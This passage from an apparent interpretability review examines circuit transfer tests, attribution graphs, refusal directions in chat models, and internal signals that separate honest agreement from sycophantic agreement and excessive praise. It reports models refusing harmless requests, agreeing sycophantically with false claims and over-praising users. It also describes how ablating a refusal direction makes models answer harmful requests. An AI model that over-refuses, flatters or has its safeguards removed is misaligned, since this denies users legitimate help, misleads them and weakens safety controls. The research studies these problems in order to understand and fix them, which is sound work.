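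A transfer test is of little use if its result is positive whatever the model is doing. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to look up the final word's partner in a memorised table and ignore the rest of the prompt. Before searching for circuits, the researchers disabled groups of components to check that the models used different ones for each rule. Disabling attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling multi-layer perceptrons did the reverse. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed this check.

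| Conditions compared | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Share of gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Copying and memorised answers, small models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The test detects separate mechanisms, at least when they are as separate as these, but it could miss subtler differences. The circuits keep or drop a connection at every position in the text at once, so two bands that used the same connection at different positions would look interchangeable.

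Circuits that look different may therefore not be different causes. Rai and colleagues found that some circuits failed to transfer, which is better evidence of different causes than low overlap would be. Overlap barely distinguished their cases, with a median of 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs where both did. Franco and colleagues compared the signals of the circuit families they found but did not run one family's circuit on the other family's prompts, so those families still need a transfer test.

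Shared components are also weak evidence. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that removing the attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons in one task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing those in another task's circuit. Such components may be necessary for a task without explaining anything particular to it.

### Dividing the task changes what is indispensable

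Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a search to avoid connections it had already used. On the Mary and John task, it found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, sharing only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time when the researchers set all other connections to zero. This shows that either circuit can do the task alone, but it doesn't show that the intact model relies on both.

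They compared many such circuits and arrived at one with only three connections, which run from the input through the first multi-layer perceptron and one head in layer 10 to the output. It chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. When they barred the search from using these three connections, it could no longer find a circuit that was right more than 80 per cent of the time, so the three looked like an essential core.

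They then separated the prompts by the order of the names. For each order, the search found small circuits that worked well without any of the three core connections. So the core was necessary for a circuit that handled the combined task, but not for one that handled only half of it.

The measure of success also affects how much the circuits from repeated runs overlap. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found that every pair of circuits shared at least 34 per cent of their combined connections when the search had to match the model's full set of probabilities. Some pairs shared as little as 6 per cent when the search only had to favour the right name. A coarser effect constrains a circuit less, so more circuits can produce it.

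### A graph for one token

An attribution graph maps the features that raise or lower a token's score on a particular prompt. The two pathways for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from such a graph. The nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the features active at each layer and position, and the logits of likely next tokens. In the version that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the weight of a link is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the rate at which it changes the target. Researchers freeze the model's attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values on that prompt so that these contributions can be added up, and then drop the weakest links.

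Each graph therefore explains scores at one position. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many prompts by grouping features that respond to the same input tokens and push the same output tokens up or down. But it still traces each graph back from the five highest logits at one position, so it doesn't explain a longer stretch of text.

One could draw a graph for every token of the reply, but labelling the graphs by hand used to be a serious obstacle. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report that a person can take one to two hours to label a single graph, which would mean at least 200 hours for a reply of 200 tokens. They had a language model do it for between 3 and 61 cents a graph and labelled 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text. Two other problems remain even when labels are cheap.

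Each graph treats the earlier part of the reply as given. If the model writes "I can't help with that", the graph for "help" has "can't" among its inputs and may correctly attribute most of the score for "help" to it, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote "can't". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence back through earlier generated tokens. Suppose 80 per cent of the score for "help" comes from "can't" and 20 per cent comes directly from the user's request, while the score for "can't" comes entirely from the request. The request then accounts for all of the score for "help", although the graph for that token alone attributes only a fifth of it to the request.

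*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds a graph for a sentence from selected tokens, so the result depends on which tokens the researchers select.

A token's graph may also contain features whose role becomes clear only once the model has written more. When Patel and colleagues' model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", many features for rivers were active, though the text had not mentioned water. The researchers let the model continue, and it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may have been part of a plan for the whole phrase, which an explanation of "Fork" alone would not reveal.

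Even if researchers could join the graphs perfectly, they would have explained only one exact reply. The probability of a refusal also includes refusals that the model did not write. As with the four openings, removing a feature could make "I can't help with that" much less likely and "Sorry, no" more likely by the same amount. The feature could then dominate the graphs for the first reply without affecting how likely the model is to refuse. To discover this, a researcher would have to consider the second reply too.

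### Features averaged over a turn

Another approach is to look for features of a whole turn, meaning one complete message from the user or the model. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens in a turn, then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild that average instead of the activations at each token. The method describes every turn with about 128 active features, however long the turn is. Averaging tends to cancel out whatever varies from word to word, leaving properties that persist, such as topic or tone.

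In one example, a model says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the most active turn-averaged features included "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". This last feature may respond to the error, which would make it a feature for a relational effect, since the text alone does not make the answer wrong. Or it may respond to a kind of puzzle that chat models often get wrong. Running it on correct answers to the same puzzles would help to distinguish the two.

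Der and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature on 2,000 turns.

| Test | Turn-averaged features | Ordinary features, ranked by peak activation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won, over all rival feature lists, for describing a turn's general traits | 87.9% | 67.0% |
| Picking out the right turn from ten, given only its features | 73.9% | 95.0% |

The averaged features more completely describe what kind of turn it is, while the ordinary ones better identify the particular text. Language models wrote the descriptions and judged both tests. When the judge was prompted in one particular way, its verdicts on the first test fell to chance. The averaged features also did better, by a smaller margin, in a comparison that used numerical similarity instead of a judge.

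Averaging loses much of the detail about individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used the averaged features to rebuild activations at each token, the error was 1.8, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. Averaging also discards the order of events. If a model starts to refuse and then complies, the average does not directly show which came first. These features are suited to studying effects on a turn's general character, but would be a poor way to find the cause of a particular word.

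They also make attribution graphs much smaller. Der and colleagues estimate that the graph of a ten-turn, 250-token conversation would need about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for ordinary features. They drew a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing to complying and finally to repeating itself. Working back from a feature for repetitive text, they found one for attempts to override safety rules and, further back, features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary features, working back led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The first account makes more sense, but it comes from one conversation and a graph that the researchers simplified by hand.

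A more systematic test gave the averaged features no clear advantage. Der and colleagues wrote a 12-paragraph set of instructions and eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The share of influence from the relevant paragraph rose for all eight questions, but it rose by similar amounts with ordinary features, and never by more than 2 percentage points.

They also tested the links by pushing one feature's direction throughout a turn and measuring the change in another feature. Stronger links tended to predict larger changes, though less reliably for averaged features than for ordinary ones. The text of the conversation stayed fixed, so these experiments show how features affect one another while the model reads an existing conversation. To show that the feature for attempts to override safety rules caused the repetition, someone would have to suppress that feature and let the model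 write its last turn again.

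## Whether a model refuses and how it refuses

A model can refuse in many different wordings, so tracing the tokens of one reply cannot explain why it refuses. Researchers have mostly sorted replies into refusals and everything else, then looked for what inside the model determines which kind it gives. Their results depend on how they sort the replies and on whether they also record how the model refused.

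### Three ways to count refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used three measures. The quickest looks only at the first token. Each family of chat models opens most of its refusals in one or two ways. Google's Gemma models tend to begin with "I cannot", for example, and Alibaba's Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues listed the first tokens of these phrases for each family, added up their probabilities to get a total, P, and converted it to log-odds:

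refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

The score is 0 when P is 0.5, about 2.2 when P is 0.9 and about −2.2 when P is 0.1. Calculating it takes little compute because the model does not have to write a reply.

For Gemma, the list contains only "I", so the score measures whether the reply begins with "I". In the example of the four openings, this grouped a state that usually refuses with one that usually complies. The score worked for Gemma because the model rarely began its answers to the harmless test instructions with "I". It might fail on a question such as "Who are you?"

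The second measure counts a reply as a refusal if any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I am unable to", appears anywhere in it. The third uses a separate model to classify the reply's content as safe or unsafe. This shows whether the reply contains what a refusal is supposed to withhold, though it does not detect refusal directly. The measures can give conflicting results in several ways.

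| Reply to a request | Begins with "I" | Contains a stock phrase | Has harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No. Please don't ask again." | No | No | No |
| "I can do that", then harmless help | Yes | No | No |
| "That isn't true", then a correction of the user's false belief | No | No | No |
| "I cannot help", then the harmful help requested | Yes | Yes | Yes |

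Arditi and colleagues found replies like those in the last two rows, and also attempts to comply that contained nothing dangerous. They reported both the phrase measure and the content measure because neither was enough alone.

People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, had three people label 450 replies, and each pair of labellers agreed on between 89.7 and 95.3 per cent of them. Many of the disputed replies asked for clarification, or mentioned a limitation and then gave partial help. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, a classifier trained to recognise refusals matched their label in 96.3 per cent of cases, and a search for stock phrases matched it in 90.0 per cent.

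*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a reply as an explicit refusal if the model states that it cannot, will not or is not allowed to do what the user asked. Warnings and silent changes of subject do not count, but a stated refusal does, even if the model then provides the content. This definition removes some of the ambiguity and makes labelling easier, but it does not measure what the model withholds.

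A reply that doesn't refuse a request may still be unhelpful. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) therefore sorts replies to harmful requests into refusals, compliance and incoherent text. In one experimental condition, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 1.6 per cent of the time, but 56 per cent of its replies were incoherent. Its average on a standard score for harmful content was 0.07 out of 1, which someone might have mistaken for a sign that the model was still refusing.

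### A direction for refusing or for saying "I"

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction that largely governed refusal. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones.

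Arditi and colleagues used the first-token score to help choose among candidate directions. Activations near the end of the network relate closely to the particular token the model is about to produce, so a direction there could change the score merely by making "I" more or less likely, without affecting whether the model refuses. They excluded late layers from the search because they wanted a higher-level cause.

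The score could not distinguish a direction for refusing from a direction for saying "I", which might also have scored very well. The search therefore had to exclude late layers to target refusal. This does not guarantee success, because an earlier direction could also work mainly by setting up a stock phrase. The measure of the reply's content is better evidence that the chosen direction affects more than the opening, since that measure depends on the rest of the reply.

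### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. Joad and colleagues collected prompts for eleven kinds of refusal. Seven concerned safety or policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice. The other four were requests too incomplete to act on, questions with no definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human, such as "Why did you hit me?"

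They found a direction for each kind by subtracting average activations in the usual way, and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, but ranged from 0.92, for crime and hate speech, to −0.06, for incomplete requests and a set of prompts from a test of excessive refusal. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had an average cosine of at least 0.95.

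Joad and colleagues then strengthened each direction in turn on 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each set. The table shows some of the results for Gemma, with the most common reason in its refusals.

| Source of the direction | Harmless prompts refused, moderate strength | Harmless prompts refused, high strength | Most common reason given |
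|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 100% | 100% | Harm or illegality (88%) |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | Harm or illegality (72%) |
| Treating the model as human | 66% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Tasks beyond its abilities | 69% | 96% | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 47% | 88% | Unclear request (76%) |

At high strength, the directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control knob and mainly differ in how they make the model refuse. For example, when they strengthened the direction from questions that treat the model as human, Gemma refused to help with stealing by explaining that it was an AI and could not act in the physical world.

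The first conclusion needs qualification, because directions have little room to differ once a model refuses almost everything. At moderate strength, the seven safety and policy directions made Gemma refuse 96 to 100 per cent of harmless prompts, while the other four produced refusal rates of 47 to 71 per cent. The direction from incomplete requests did not raise the rate at all at that strength. In Qwen 7B, it barely changed the refusal rate even at the strength Joad and colleagues chose for their main results. So the safety and policy directions raise refusal about equally, and most of the others reach similar rates only at higher strength.

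The reasons given for refusing differ clearly in Gemma but less so in the other models. With the direction from questions that treat the model as human, Llama 3 8B cited harm or illegality in 48 per cent of refusals and Qwen in 64 per cent. Inability was not the main reason in either model. These figures come from only 25 prompts per direction, and a language model classified the reasons.

A direction might also reflect the subjects of the prompts used to find it. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep their subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and recalculated the directions. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites produced gains of 4 to 7, and two produced none. The directions therefore seem to reflect the reason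 for refusing to some extent, independently of the subject.

### Features shared between kinds

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind these directions. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that were active more often on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered. In one middle layer of Gemma, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. The researchers describe a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and others that appear in only one or a few kinds and affect the style or subject.

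This fits the steering results, since directions made largely from the same features should have similar effects. But the refusals may have less in common than the overlap suggests. Ten of the eleven kinds were compared against the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that was rarely active on those prompts was more likely to appear in all ten lists.

Some shared features also responded to different things in different data. A language model labelled one of them as a feature for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets together, but as a feature for unsupported media when given only requests beyond a model's abilities. The feature may respond to something more general than either label, or to several unrelated things.

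Gemma originally refused every prompt in a test by Joad and colleagues. After they neutralised the direction for safety refusals, it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of prompts in the four groups unrelated to safety, compared with 0 to 15 per cent in the safety and policy groups. Safety refusals therefore depend heavily on this direction, while the other kinds also rely on something else.

### Changing the words of a refusal

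A direction that affects both whether and how a model refuses can be hard to study, because both may change at once. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, largely avoided this problem by starting with requests that Gemma 2 9B already refused. They asked it to reveal its hidden instructions, and it usually declined with remarks about being a language model. They then added the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones.

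Gemma mostly continued to refuse, but its responses mentioned danger and harm more often. The rate of words and phrases from a list of safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the altered model refused to provide anything that could harm others, which the prompt had not requested.

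The experiment used only ten prompts. The average before the change depended heavily on one reply with a rate of 13.6, while five of the ten replies contained no safety vocabulary. At the greatest strength, all ten had a rate of at least 3.8, so the increase does not come from a few unusual replies. But the safety vocabulary included phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more discussion of harm.

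The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, while adding a random direction gave 0.22. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the direction added in the earlier experiment carries information about the wording of refusals, while the one added here mostly carries information about the type of request.

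The same groups of features that appear to affect the wording of a refusal when a model is already refusing can also cause it to refuse when it otherwise would not. When Khindkar and Povarova activated the features for harmful requests while Gemma processed 50 ordinary questions, it refused eight of them, in one case warning that learning a language was potentially dangerous. Activating the features for questions about the model produced seven refusals, which tended to mention that it was a language model. Activating random features produced no refusals in 150 attempts.

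In another test, Khindkar and Povarova disabled features associated with questions about the model itself and measured its replies to 20 such questions in several ways.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to stock phrases | 100% | 35% |
| Formal refusals according to a judge model | 65% | 40% |
| Deflections according to the judge | 35% | 50% |
| Neither, according to the judge | 0% | 10% |

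According to the phrase measure, most of the refusals had disappeared, but the judge still classified 90 per cent of the replies as refusals or deflections. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.55, included no change. With 20 prompts, a modest increase in disclosure could have gone undetected. But the features made a large difference if the effect to be explained is the use of stock phrases, and little or none if it is withholding information.

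### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they also need cases where only one is present, such as harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that the chat software adds to show that the model should reply. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the second. A harmful request that the model accepted therefore resembled other harmful requests at the first position and harmless ones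 at the second.

Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so the two could not be distinguished by measuring refusal. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which they should have opposite effects. They added a question to a harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

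The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusals, since models don't refuse by saying "Certainly". The other result is harder to interpret because the reported "refusal rate" in this task was the rate of answering "No", as a reader pointed out in a comment on an online summary of the work. The model might have answered "No" because it still judged the request harmless, or because the refusal direction favours negative words. One of the researchers replied that the direction might work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal tokens. The researcher also thought it was an open question whether models represent the idea of declining to answer, or whether refusing is just producing those tokens.

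Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, so much of the usual direction may reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found more overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine of 0.41. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied with the task, such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment.

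Whether a refusal is mistaken depends on the request, since the same words may be appropriate for another request. One internal cause could therefore explain why the model refuses both a harmful request and a harmless one without explaining why the second refusal is a mistake. To explain the mistake, we would also need to know why the model treated the harmless request like a harmful one.

### Later tests of the separation

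Several later studies support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the direction for harm in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanied refusal. The two were nearly orthogonal at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The model detected harm in its middle layers in a form shared by several languages, while the change associated with refusal was largest in late layers. This could explain how a model detects harmful requests in many languages but refuses them more reliably in some than in others.

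A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself that two features are separate, as it was for the directions that track correctness. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a similarly low cosine first suggested separate features, but that this interpretation failed when the researchers varied harmfulness and alarming vocabulary independently.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used patching to study which information refusal depends on. It exchanged parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, starting with a single direction for harm and then adding other moral content. Exchanging more of this content had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but affected its refusals hardly more than exchanging the harm direction alone. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore depends on information about harm but not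 much on wider moral information. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals did respond to the wider content.

Harmfulness and refusal can thus be different variables with a causal link between them. If a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and failed to act on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish these failures, which call for different remedies. Better safety data might help with the first, while the second requires changing how the model uses what it has recognised. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that aims at the second by coupling the directions for harmfulness and refusal.

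Zhong and Li found evidence of a further step in late layers, where a model may fail to express a refusal it has already computed. Something that causes a model to write "I cannot" could act at this last step, while something that causes it to judge the request harmful would act much earlier, but either would change the refusal rate.

### What the yes-or-no question guarantees

Sorting replies into refusals and everything else guarantees that a single number can serve as the cause, as with any yes-or-no effect. But there may be no direction in the model's activations that tracks this number, and a direction found with one set of requests may not work on others. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that tracks the number and works on other requests in each of the 13 models they tested, which is a substantive result.

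However, their method could not have shown that only one direction would work. They computed a candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position they considered, then selected the most effective one. This would yield a single direction even if many others worked nearly as well. They also studied only refusals of harmful requests, so their result does not show whether the same direction controls refusals for other reasons.

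Joad and colleagues found eleven directions, but this alone does not show that refusal has eleven causes. Suppose a model has one internal number for danger and another for inability. It refuses whenever their sum is more than 2, and gives danger or inability as its reason, depending on which number is larger.

| State | Danger | Inability | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses, citing harm |
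| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refuses, citing inability |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answers |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | Refuses, citing harm |

The directions for danger and inability are at right angles, yet raising either number by 2 turns state C into a refusal. The proportionate cause of refusing is whether the sum of the two numbers exceeds 2, which is more general than either danger or inability. If the danger number were always 0, the model would still refuse in state B, much as Gemma still refused some requests without the safety direction. Refusal nevertheless depends on position along a single direction, the one in which the sum increases.

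The typical cosines Joad and colleagues found are also compatible with a common direction. If each of their eleven directions had a cosine of 0.7 with that direction and they were otherwise unrelated, any two of them would have a cosine of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Real models may be more complicated. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work Khindkar and Povarova build on, found several directions that affect refusal independently. A single sum would not explain this.

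If the effect is the reason the model gives for refusing, the sum is not enough. The model gives different reasons in states A and B even though the sum is the same, so the proportionate cause must also include which number is larger. Joad and colleagues distinguished five outcomes: citing harm, citing inability, citing an unclear request, refusing without a reason and not refusing. If the effect is which of these five occurs, its cause may need to include as many as four numbers.

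Khindkar and Povarova's main experiment resembles a move from state B to state D. The danger number rises from 0 to 4, and the model keeps refusing but changes its reason.

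## Honest and sycophantic agreement in the same words

When a model refuses, its reply gives a stated reason, but when it agrees, the reply can reveal less. Suppose a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think?" and the model replies "I think 18 − 12 = 5". The model has agreed with the user. If it would have answered 6 without the user's opinion, it has also agreed despite being able to answer correctly, which is what researchers usually mean by sycophantic agreement.

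| User's claim | Model's reply | Model's answer when the user makes no claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | A shared mistake |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | A disagreement in which the model is wrong |

Three of these replies are identical, but each is a different effect, so no grouping of output tokens can separate them. To tell whether the model agrees with the user, we need the user's claim as well as the reply. To tell whether it agrees despite knowing better, we also need the correct answer and some measure of what the model knows. "Agrees with the user" is the coarser effect because it covers honest agreement, sycophantic agreement and the shared mistake.

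### Definitions and a test of knowledge

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate internal causes of three behaviours. In genuine agreement the model repeats a correct claim, and in sycophantic agreement it repeats a false one. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right. They studied five chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements.

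To exclude shared mistakes, they kept a question only if the model reliably answered it correctly when the user expressed no view. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one and appear in at least 80 per cent of 50 sampled replies. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies a similar rule because a model that agrees with a false claim may not know that it is false.

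This filter leaves only questions that the model would have answered correctly without the user's claim. When the model says 6 to a user who said 6, the claim therefore probably made little difference, whereas the model says 5 only because the user did. Genuine agreement, defined this way, may be no more than answering correctly when the user happens to be right.

### One direction that becomes two

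Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour from differences in average activations at the token that ends the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. The cosine similarity between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout. The other four models showed the same pattern.

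Classifying replies gave similar results. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions distinguished agreement from disagreement with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but distinguished honest from sycophantic agreement with only 53 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. In late layers, accuracy on honest versus sycophantic agreement was 93 per cent.

The researchers then steered the models with each direction. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

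| Model | Direction | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These layers might correspond to the two grains of effect. A variable in the early layers seems to distinguish agreement from disagreement, but not between kinds of agreement, so it would fit the broad effect "agrees with the user". The later directions would fit the narrower effects.

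However, the activations come from the end of the reply, so the order of the layers shows how the model processes a finished reply, which may differ from how it produced its answer. The models almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions unless steered, so the researchers must have supplied the examples of sycophantic agreement. The steering effects also began only around layer 20. If the early variable caused agreement in general, adding it in early layers should have made the models agree with false claims. The early layers contain information suited to the broad effect, but these experiments don't show that it causes the effect.

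*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) provides better evidence of an early cause of agreement in general. Buchan took activations from Llama 3 8B just before it replied and found the direction that leads from agreement to disagreement. Adding it at layer 8 made the model agree less with users' opinions and also with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Adding a direction at layer 24 did almost nothing.

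Sycophantic agreement fell much more than honest agreement. On some matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. Agreement on these topics started at 93 per cent and fell by 89 per cent of its value. Agreement with true statements started at 96 per cent and fell by only 14 per cent of its value. Because the starting points were similar, the difference can't be explained by one kind having further to fall. But this compares tastes with well-known facts, and the model may have had a firm answer only for the facts.

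### A direction for sycophancy or for falsehood

In the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, honest and sycophantic agreement also differ in whether the reply is true. Their directions might separate in later layers only because the model's activations by then encode whether the text it was given is true.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose the activations contain two independent quantities, one for whether the reply matches the user's claim and one for whether the reply is true. Switching from disagreement to agreement moves the activations by a distance a along the first, and switching from false to true moves them by t along the second. Compare each kind of agreement with a disagreement about the same claim:

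- sycophantic agreement differs from a correct disagreement by (+a, −t)
- genuine agreement differs from an incorrect disagreement by (+a, +t)

The cosine between these two directions is

(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

The cosine is 0.99 when t is 0.07 times a, and falls to 0.07 when t is 0.93 times a. A truth signal that grows with depth until it is nearly as strong as the agreement signal would therefore reproduce the fall that Vennemeyer and colleagues observed, even if the model had no internal variable for sycophancy.

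Such a model could also pass the steering test. Adding the sycophantic direction pushes it towards the user's answer and towards false answers. Both pushes favour agreement if the user is wrong, but they oppose each other and may cancel if the user is right. Subtracting the genuine direction pushes the model away from the user's answer and away from true answers, so both pushes reduce agreement with a true claim and oppose each other when the claim is false. The proportionate cause of sycophantic agreement would then be the balance between two quantities that also affect other behaviour.

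Evidence from Ying and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this account. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer multiple-choice questions from users who stated a preferred answer. They compared replies in which the model switched from its original answer to the user's with replies in which it kept its original answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely distinguished the two kinds of reply, with an AUROC of about 0.55. If sycophantic agreement differed from honest answers mainly along the usual truth direction, these probes should have done much better.

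But their model chose among lettered options, while the replies in the earlier study stated the claim in full, as in "I think 18 − 12 = 5". Those replies look more like the statements on which truth probes work well, so running an ordinary truth probe on them would be a more direct test.

### Room to rise and room to fall

The steering effects could have looked selective even if both directions only controlled agreement in general. Because of the filter, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one. Adding a general agreement direction would raise sycophantic agreement but could not raise genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement but could not lower sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero.

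One of their checks removed from each direction whatever it shared with the directions for the other two behaviours. Steering remained selective, but that does not rule out a general push. If two directions are already nearly at right angles, removing one barely changes the other. In the simple model with a equal to t, removing the genuine direction leaves the sycophantic direction intact, including its push towards agreement.

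A test on SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark, is more informative because neither rate starts at its limit. Its questions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport, often attract misconceptions, and the user suggests an answer.

| Steering of Qwen3-30B | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic direction added | 52.7% | 6.3% |
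| Sycophantic direction subtracted | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Genuine direction added | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Genuine direction subtracted | 49.6% | 5.3% |

Agreement with true claims could rise to at least 9.1 per cent, but adding the sycophantic direction raised it by only 0.1 points. This is good evidence against a single control for agreement. The effects are small, though, even at eight times the steering strength of the main experiment. The researchers also did not filter these questions for knowledge, so agreement with a false claim includes cases where the language model shares the mistake. The result does not answer the objection about truth, since the model with two quantities predicts the same pattern.

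The results on SYCON-Bench, which tests whether a model gives way over several turns, were mixed. Adding the sycophantic direction made Qwen3-30B give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions increased the number of times it reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Together, the benchmarks make it likely that there is more than one control, but they don't show that any control is specific to agreement that contradicts the model's own knowledge.

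### Praise and excessive praise

Sycophantic praise is easier to separate from agreement, partly because the researchers added praise to replies regardless of whether the model agreed, so nothing in the data linked the two. They also measured how steering affected praise using a different task, in which the model completed a sentence beginning "you are".

It is also unclear whether the direction corresponds to excessive praise or to praise in general, because the data contained no deserved praise for comparison. Vennemeyer and colleagues described the user as a mathematics professor so that calling the user brilliant over 18 − 12 would always be excessive.

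In their follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure excessive praise directly. They score the praise in a reply and subtract the amount the user's contribution deserves, given the ability expected of that user. Warm praise for solving a simple sum may suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. This score matched people's judgements of excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.70 for a language model acting as judge. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3 per cent of replies about chemistry.

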